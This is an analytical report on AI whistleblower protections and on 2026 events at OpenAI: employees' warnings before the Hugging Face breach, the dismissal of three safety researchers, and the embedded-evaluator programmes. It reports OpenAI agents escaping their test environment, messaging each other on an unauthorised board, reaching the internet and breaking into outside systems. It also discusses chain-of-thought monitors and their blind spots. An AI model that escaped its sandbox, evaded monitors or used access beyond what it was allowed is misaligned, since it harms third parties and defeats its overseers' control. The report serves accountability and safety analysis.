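The main objection is that "danger" is too vague. People in the same laboratory disagree widely about the chance of losing control of AI, and some sincerely think that training the next model is reckless. If that belief were enough to qualify for protection, an employee who expected a bad performance review could report the danger first and become much harder to dismiss. Managers would also struggle to tell which arguments about risk counted as protected reports.

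SB 53 deals with some of this by requiring a specific and substantial danger, reasonable cause to believe in it, and a connection to one of the listed kinds of catastrophe. Federal law has used similar wording for decades to protect civil servants who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Cases under that law mostly concern things that already exist, such as an unsafe aircraft, so it is harder to say how a court would treat a forecast about what a model might do after six more months of training.

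The other objection, about trade secrets, is stronger for dangers than for breaches, because the evidence of a danger is often technical and could itself help a competitor or an attacker. In California, SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns officials or managers about a danger that breaks no law, but not if she tells a newspaper. EU law sometimes protects an employee who tells a newspaper, but only about a breach.

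California's compromise is better for dangers that break no law. A vague standard does less harm when only officials and people inside the company receive the reports, and the Attorney General can ignore weak reports. California made a mistake by protecting so few employees, because limiting who receives a report already addresses most of the concern about secrets.

### The federal bill and pre-emption

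A bill in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies when they report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let others steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety.

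That last category would protect some reports of dangers that break no existing law, and it does not have California's threshold of 50 casualties. The bill's stated purpose is to prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers. It would make it safer for employees to ask questions, but it is not a substitute for California's monthly updates.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to the responsible committee's chairman in support of the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

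The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control the Senate by 56 seats to 44, and they think it is not yet clear what Congress will do about AI. The bill's sponsors are evenly split between the parties, which should help it survive the change of control.

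Congress could also weaken the existing protections by pre-empting state law, or replacing or blocking it with federal law. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

A pre-emption measure that banned state laws regulating AI developers would probably remove SB 53's employee protections, because they apply only to those companies. Section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive because it applies to every employer, but it protects reports of lawbreaking, and the ban would leave fewer state AI laws whose violation an employee could report. The product engineer who found a false safety statement would need to identify some other law that the statement violated. Congress could prevent this loss of protection by exempting employment protections from the ban, or by passing Grassley's bill at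 the same time.

### Use so far

Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised figures every year on the employee reports that the office has reviewed under the state's law. The figures will not include reports that stayed inside a company, so they cannot show whether developers send the monthly updates or what the updates contain.

EU countries must send the Commission yearly figures on reports to their authorities and on the investigations that followed, if they hold such figures centrally. These figures also omit internal reports. Protection for employees who report infringements of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Under the timetable Kinstellar gave, an employee who reported one that day could have waited until 9 November for feedback, so the courts have had very little time to hear a complaint about a missed deadline.

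## OpenAI, 2026: employees warn executives before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast to keep to the release schedule.

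### What insiders saw and wrote

The emails became public at the end of September, when Frenkel, Volz and Freedman described them in the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. The reporters had seen some of the messages and relied on unnamed employees for the rest. A congressional letter later cited the emails. The other main source is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August.

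| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models in tests | The reporters viewed messages |
| Employees asked about weaknesses in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety | The reporters viewed messages |
| Executives replied that tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time | The reporters may have read the replies or heard about them from employees |
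| OpenAI added no security measures in response | Unnamed employees |
| Leaders brushed aside similar questions for months, or acted too slowly | Two unnamed employees |
| An internal team saw unauthorised internet access in late May | OpenAI's report |
| Staff on call let a suspicious test continue in late June | OpenAI's report |

In the full article, which DT Next republished, the reporters don't name the executives who replied or say whether the two employees also used OpenAI's formal channel for safety concerns. They date the emails only to "months before" the breach. Employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

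OpenAI's report gives a more exact timeline of what other staff saw. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw internet access that the test's rules did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that the test did not need to stop.

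OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the message board or what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents got into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but the leaders who later needed the information did not have it. The two employees' emails did reach top executives, but they probably came before the May sighting. If so, the employees were warning about a gap in monitoring, not reporting an escape.

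### What OpenAI concedes and what it changed

In the report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post summarising the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI admitted that it was wrong not to act sooner, rather than only that it had the chance. It also acknowledged in the post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs had contributed to the incident. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI missed warning signs before Hugging Face breach*, read the report as showing that the company had missed signs and failed to act on them.

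These concessions concern signs that models were misbehaving, and they don't show what executives told the two employees or whether the reply was reasonable. OpenAI wrote that the report focused on technical lessons and that the company was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

A 91-page outside analysis was published the same day, but its scope excluded the emails, the May sighting and the June alert. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

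When the Times asked about the warnings, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety, had internal channels for reporting safety issues and took concerns seriously. He said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". The article quotes no denial that the emails existed or that executives had answered as the employees said.

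By then OpenAI had changed several of its practices. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning (chain-of-thought monitoring) during all reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error with rewards, and during all tests in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This provides much of what the two employees seem to have wanted.

OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who may stop a test. For the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to continue the test on 27 June, which they let run because they saw no need to stop it.

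### A reply about the schedule

Executives could have checked the employees' factual claim about whether OpenAI was adequately monitoring these tests. The reported reply explained why executives wanted the tests to go ahead quickly. It may have been honest, but it left out whether anyone had looked into the monitoring, so the employees had nothing to check.

The executives did not have to justify this reply to anyone independent. They wanted to release the models on time, and they also had the power to decide whether a warning was worth a delay. No director, compliance officer or outside evaluator had to see the exchange. If a member of the Safety and Security Committee had received the warning and the reply, she could have asked which tests had no monitoring and how long it would take to add it.

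The warning might have reached OpenAI's board if the employees had used the anonymous channel that California's SB 53 requires. If they were covered employees and had filed a report on 10 April, OpenAI would have had to give them an update by about 10 May. If the company shared such reports with its directors at the end of each quarter, the directors would have received this one on 30 June, eleven days before the agents got into Hugging Face. But a warning about missing monitoring might not have met the law's definitions before anyone had seen an agent escape.

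OpenAI's new escalation rules address the failure in May better than they address the response to the emails. They apply when an employee or an automated system detects a model misbehaving, so a team that sees an agent on the internet should know whom to call. They don't cover an employee who thinks the company isn't watching closely enough but hasn't yet detected any misbehavior. She would still be asking the executives who set the schedule to slow it down.

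OpenAI could require that any written warning about missing safeguards, along with the executives' reply, go to someone who is not responsible for the release date. Executives would then have to write an answer that another person could question, though an engineer could not stop a test just by sending an email.

People outside the company had an advantage over the employees because they could demonstrate the weaknesses they found. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI's systems and told the company how. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. An employee who warns that nobody is watching a test may have no such proof until something goes wrong.

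### Whether hindsight makes the warning look better

OpenAI could fairly argue that a large company receives warnings all the time. After an accident, someone can usually find an email that predicted it, but nobody looks for emails that predicted accidents that never happened. The employees also spoke to the Times after the breach had made the warnings seem justified.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report, gives this argument some support. Five people said that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Many of these concerns were about theft by outsiders. In 2023, for example, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate OpenAI, and he later shared it with some directors. If any complaint about security counts as a warning of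 the Hugging Face breach, there was bound to be one.

Some of the complaints were much more closely related to the breach. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test models. OpenAI said it now reviews them regularly. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed it "identifying risks and responding decisively".

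The two emails are also harder to dismiss as lucky guesses because they described a gap that the employees believed already existed. Executives could have asked which monitors were running, without having to predict what an agent would do in July. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests behind the breach, although it was already using them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

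The warning does not match the breach exactly, however. OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitors, so the version available in the spring might have missed the activity. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, whereas the executives' reported reply concerned models with a release date. The published accounts of the emails don't establish whether the warning covered the prototype.

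The hindsight argument is weakest for the May sighting and the June alert, because staff had already seen agents doing things the tests did not allow and were not making predictions.

To decide whether the executives were careless or unlucky, someone independent would need every written warning about testing from the year before the breach, including those that came to nothing. For each one, the record would have to show:

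- when the employee sent it, what she claimed and who received it
- whether anyone checked the claim
- what the recipient replied, and why
- what OpenAI changed, and what happened afterwards

Suppose executives received 120 such warnings (an invented figure), and 12 of them said that new models lacked monitoring in tests. If executives had acted on most of the other 108 but on none of the 12, they could not easily argue that the danger was clear only in hindsight, because they would have repeatedly neglected the same subject. But if only the two emails had mentioned monitoring, and executives had also rejected dozens of equally plausible warnings without harm, the breach would look more like bad luck. The employees' claim that colleagues had raised the matter for months supports the first possibility, but it comes from people whose warnings OpenAI had rejected.

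The time and resources needed to act on a warning also matter. If each of 50 warnings delayed a release by two days, the company would lose 100 days, and no executive could agree to that without good reason. But OpenAI already had a monitoring system and could have extended it. After the breach, the company paused some training and moved staff to security work, which it said came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

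### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes Bonta's two claims. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, he alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in law means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

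He wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each company, the penalties would total only $400,000. An order to change how OpenAI tests models could cost the company far more.

Bonta blamed the breach on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" and rapid development over safety and accountability (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped (The Vanguard, 2026). In a newsletter on 22 November, he wrote that the company had "disregarded red flags" (Reuters, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit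 against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). The red flags could be the signs in May and June, the employees' emails or both.

The emails could support the claim that OpenAI misled the public. If executives had a written warning about poor monitoring while the company was promising constant oversight, they would find it harder to argue that the promise was an honest mistake. Bonta would still have to show that the warning was accurate and that the company made the promise after receiving it.

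OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Pusateri said the company had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). The state points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, the month before the Hugging Face breach.

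Pusateri also said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his full reply, in which he said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

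The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has answered the state's questions. Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. If Bonta is right, even a state official with a subpoena has struggled to get a full answer. His office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, and SB 53 would protect some OpenAI employees who come forward.

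By late November, no court had ruled on the allegations. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account. Myrow cautioned that a settlement before trial could prevent this. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records about Hugging Face, which may include the two emails and the replies. To test the hindsight argument, Bonta would have to ask for much more, including the warnings that executives acted on and those that proved wrong.

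## OpenAI, October 2026: three safety researchers dismissed

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers who had all publicly criticised the company or its direction. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The three believe OpenAI dismissed them for speaking out, which it denies. They also say the company never told them in writing what they had done wrong.

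### What the three were working on

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors work only if a model writes out its reasoning in a form that people or software can read, which researchers call monitorability. A model that did more of its thinking internally would leave less text to check. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve monitorability, and Wang was a co-author.

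Some AI company staff spent the summer of 2026 discussing efforts to build such models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal report. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a copy. He says he had removed the company's secrets from it.

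Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt too, because METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the breach. The scope of METR's work caused some friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

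All three were outspoken on X in September. Balesni wrote on the 10th that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Wang warned about rushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors.

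### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". He also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

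Security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators believed that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes messages after a chosen time. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

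In a statement on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had broken its policies and "the trust essential to our work". It did not name them, but the Journal did. The three researchers then wrote to OpenAI's directors and safety bodies, and published the letter on 8 October. OpenAI's research leaders replied on X the next day, saying the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the text reproduced by Financial Express.

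### Where the accounts differ

| Subject | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | Korbak and Balesni believe it was their work on safety |
| Confidential information | The three mishandled it | They never shared it with anyone outside the company |
| Contact with outsiders | Signal was not an approved channel, though its use was not the only reason | The contacts were part of their work, and directors and executives knew about them |
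| Wang's access to an executive's email | The company had no problem with the access itself | OpenAI told her this was the reason |
| Further misconduct | There was a breach of trust that the letter does not describe | They received no written explanation |

OpenAI could be right that the researchers broke its rules, and the researchers could be right that they leaked nothing. An employee can break a rule about handling information without any secret reaching an outsider, for example by discussing an authorised subject on an unapproved app. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for the same conduct.

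Each researcher also reports being given a different reason. Korbak says the company cited the way he had communicated with METR but did not say which messages it meant. According to The Indian Express, Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as suggesting that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly entering an executive's inbox. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and nearly a year earlier she had asked IT staff to remove it. She says that in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, because her phone mixed the two inboxes, and told the executive immediately.

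The different reasons don't show that OpenAI invented any of them, because one inquiry can uncover three kinds of misconduct. But the company said it had no problem with Wang's access, so it is unclear what she did wrong. Outsiders can't assess the alleged additional breach of trust, and the researchers can't rebut an accusation that nobody has described to them.

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a good reason not to publish an employee's file, but a weaker reason not to explain the dismissal to the employee in writing. If OpenAI had given each researcher a written explanation, they could have decided whether to publish it. OpenAI's lawyers would probably have advised against giving one, because a written reason can become evidence in a lawsuit.

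The dismissals could also have resulted from a poor investigation rather than a wish to silence critics. Balesni wrote that part of him hoped so, and mentioned paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Investigators who already suspected Greenblatt might easily have read a deleted chat with him as a sign of guilt. The same article reports that OpenAI said it found a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details.

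### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in April 2024 that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had also worked on it.

The official reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal was that he had shared a brainstorming document outside the company. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he called the document benign and said he had sent it to three external researchers.

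Aschenbrenner also described an earlier dispute, over his 2023 memo about China. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 summary, Aschenbrenner shared the memo with the board after a major security incident. Human resources gave him an official warning for it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before OpenAI dismissed him months later, investigators questioned him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done during the board crisis. He says OpenAI told him at his dismissal that the memo was why he was getting "a firing and not a warning".

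If his account is right, sharing the document was the offence and the memo made the punishment harsher, so OpenAI's stated reason could be true but incomplete. Taking a security concern to the directors is also very different from sending a document to outsiders, because the directors are responsible for the company and entitled to know its secrets.

Aschenbrenner could at least name the document and quote the explanation he says he received. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI may have said less about the 2026 dismissals because that specific explanation had made it look worse.

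### How California's rules might apply

California's SB 53 covers the kind of retaliation the researchers allege, but they would find it difficult to use. This analysis is based on public accounts, and a court with the messages, policies and personnel records could reach a different conclusion. The main press reports mention no legal claim by the researchers, though a claim in private arbitration might never reach the press.

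A researcher who sued under SB 53 would first have to show that the law covered his or her job. Korbak helped to investigate agents that had escaped their tests, so he probably qualifies as someone responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Balesni's work on monitorability probably qualifies too. The press has reported less about Wang's duties.

The researcher would then need to have made a protected report. Balesni's conversations with a director and a senior executive might count, and so might Korbak's warnings to his superiors. The posts on X would not count, nor would messages to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is a permitted recipient under SB 53.

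The content of the warnings also matters, because the law requires a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. "This design would let agents plan an attack that our monitors can't see" is much closer to that standard than "The industry should agree to keep models' reasoning readable," which is a policy proposal. A court would need to know which of these the researchers had said, and to whom.

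Finally, the researcher would have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. Korbak had been raising concerns about monitorability for months, and OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of it at the same hour. But the company also had a leak to investigate, on the subject the three knew best, so the timing supports both explanations. The researcher would also have to show that the people who decided on the dismissals knew about the protected reports. Glaese would have known that Korbak wanted more access for METR if he told her directly, but a security investigator might not have.

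If the researcher proved all this, OpenAI would have to prove, to the law's higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. It would need to produce the policy, evidence that the researcher broke it, and examples of how it had treated other people. The investigators questioned more people than the three OpenAI dismissed. Suppose five of those questioned (an invented figure) had used disappearing messages with outside researchers, and OpenAI kept the two who had never criticised it. That would weaken the company's defence considerably. The defence would look much stronger if OpenAI had also dismissed a colleague with no record of dissent for the same conduct.

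Because the messages have vanished, OpenAI can't quote them to prove a leak and the researchers can't produce them to show that they revealed nothing, though Greenblatt could testify. He denies leaking confidential information to The Information and says he never shares it with reporters. METR has since hired him.

SB 53 also has a gap that affects any employee who works with outside evaluators. If OpenAI dismissed Balesni purely because he spoke too much to safety organisations, that could be lawful under SB 53. To claim its protection, he would have to connect the dismissal to something he told a director, an executive or an official. California's older law, section 1102.5, would help only if one of the researchers had reported a suspected breach of law or OpenAI suspected that one of them was about to.

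The legislature could close this gap by expanding the list of permitted recipients to include evaluators whom a company has formally admitted. The company would already have vetted these people and bound them to confidentiality, so protecting employees' disclosures to them would add little risk of a leak.

### Representative Casar's questions

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and other House Democrats, 20 in all, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals and OpenAI's security incidents. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. Among other things, they wanted to know:

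- what the three had shared, and with whom
- why OpenAI considered this a reason for dismissal
- whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies

They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until there was independent oversight.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered the members privately. Its response to an earlier letter gives some idea of what a reply might contain. Congressman Greg Casar wrote to the company in August about the Hugging Face breach, and it answered on 31 August. According to a follow-up letter from his office, OpenAI pointed him to a conference presentation, a blog post and other material that it or its evaluators had already published. Casar called the company's unwillingness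 to provide the information "deeply concerning" and asked for a better answer by 15 September. The members complained in their October letter that the August reply had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives before the breach.

Individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer by letter, though a committee can issue a subpoena. Casar's first two questions are the ones the researchers say OpenAI never answered for them. The company could answer in general terms, for example by saying whether it found a technical secret in a message to an outsider, without revealing the secret.

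### The letter's requests

In their October letter, the researchers made three recommendations, which Mowshowitz quotes: OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, keep its most advanced models monitorable, and continue to support open discussion between its researchers and the wider safety field. The researchers also wanted OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, and to share the letter widely inside the company. They did not ask for their jobs back.

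OpenAI agreed with almost everything. In a memo to staff on 7 October, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. In its public reply two days later, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and supported a commitment to monitorability by the whole industry, including itself.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. He thinks OpenAI would be convincing only if it did something that required a sacrifice, such as letting outspoken employees keep their jobs and do no worse in their careers, which could take years to show. The promise about auditors was easier to check, because OpenAI soon published its arrangements.

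### Embedded evaluators and the staff they may talk to

On 12 September, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Evaluators can read test results and logs without talking to employees, but they have to know which ones to ask for. Suppose an engineer knows that a monitor was off for two days during a training run. The safety report doesn't mention it, and the logs are millions of lines long. If she can informally tell an evaluator which two days to look at, he can check her claim in an afternoon. Otherwise, he may never find the gap. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind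 spots.

Anthropic went first, announcing in October that METR staff would get employee-like access to its offices, hardware, internal tools and systems. It said employees should share information with them, except for a few categories with a high risk of leaking, including model architectures (the internal designs of models). Employees can therefore assume that they may answer METR's questions outside those categories.

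OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, when it announced four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
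| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; it can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's rules for talking to staff are the reverse of Anthropic's. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo may talk to substantively. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. The engineer who knows about the monitor would therefore risk the company learning that she had come forward.

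What employees say is also hard to publish. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This right is useful because readers would notice if OpenAI refused often. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to publicly explain the limits on its work an essential part of the agreement.

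Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the group's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may request redactions of other non-public information. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This gives the committee information that OpenAI's executives have not edited, which would have been useful before the Hugging Face breach.

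Critics quickly compared the programme with Altman's pledge. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI had admitted METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners but concluded that the programme fell short of the pledge.

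They are right about the pledge, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no access to Slack could not do most jobs at OpenAI. But the programme is a pilot, and Transluce expects broader access for a second assessment in early 2027. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list.

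The list also partly meets the researchers' request for clear rules. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over conversations that were part of his job, whereas an employee on Apollo's list has explicit permission to talk. The list is much less useful to employees who aren't on it. The request in the letter was for rules on working with safety organisations generally, including those without a contract, but the list covers only one project. A researcher can't tell from it whether she may discuss a draft paper with someone at Redwood.

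### Secrecy and the fear of speaking

OpenAI has strong reasons to protect the designs of its models. A competitor could copy a new architecture from a fairly short description, and OpenAI would lose an expensive advantage. According to The Free Press Journal, a Saudi national was arrested a few weeks before the dismissals on suspicion of bugging sensitive meetings at the company. Anthropic withholds architectures even from METR, to which it has promised much wider access.

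Secrecy can also serve safety. If Pachocki was right that reports about Astra might push rivals to build less readable models, an employee who leaked the technique to warn people about it could have helped it spread. A company that cannot trust its staff with secrets may admit fewer outsiders, which would leave the evaluators worse off.

Disappearing messages are harder to judge. Korbak calls them "basic security best practice", and they protect a conversation if somebody steals the phone. They also destroy the record an employer would need to find out whether a secret had left the company. OpenAI could reasonably forbid them for work, as long as it told employees beforehand and gave them another secure way to talk to evaluators.

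Searching personal phones is riskier for staff than searching company laptops. An employee's phone may hold messages to her lawyer or a draft complaint to the Attorney General, and an investigator looking for one leak could come across a lawful report about something else. OpenAI could have an outside lawyer search the phones and read only named conversations.

Most of the evidence that the dismissals frightened other employees comes from people on one side of the dispute. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that staff will be too scared to tell the auditors "what's really going on". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, warned people at the company that they could lose their jobs at any moment. Mowshowitz observed in October that current staff had not commented. They may have been afraid, but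 they may also have accepted the company's explanation or preferred to stay out of the dispute.

The dismissals deter other researchers even if OpenAI didn't mean to punish anyone. A researcher deciding whether to tell Apollo about the monitor knows that Korbak was dismissed after talking to evaluators as part of his job, and that Wang was dismissed after, by her account, reporting her own mistake. OpenAI has given the researcher no way to tell whether they were dismissed for something else that she would never do. The sensible choice for her is to say nothing, so the company loses information that it is paying for evaluators to find.

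OpenAI has asked its staff to trust an investigation they can't inspect, while outsiders are asking to check the company's claims about safety. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which could appoint someone from outside the company to read the file. That person could report whether the evidence supports the reasons OpenAI gave, and whether the company kept other employees who had done the same things. The report would need to answer both questions directly, but could do so without revealing anything about Astra's design. The published summary of the WilmerHale review gave no such direct answer to the allegation that Altman had misled his board.

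## Letters, resignations and staff pressure across companies in 2026

Employees of several AI companies had been jointly pressing their leaders for months before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. They signed letters, organised in group chats and, in a few cases, resigned publicly. By mid-September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly supported slowing AI development. It is unclear whether employees persuaded them, because the companies' own models had broken into other organisations' computers that summer, which may also have influenced them.

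### Letters about the Pentagon and the pace of AI

Anthropic clashed with senior Trump administration officials earlier in the year. Its researchers then complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, as Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also signed letters at important moments in their companies' dealings with the government.

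Curi doesn't explain how the researchers complicated the talks. A chief executive who expects his best engineers to resign over a contract term has good reason to reject it, but Google's leaders signed their Pentagon contract despite receiving a letter with about 600 names. The letters probably mattered most where leadership already had doubts.

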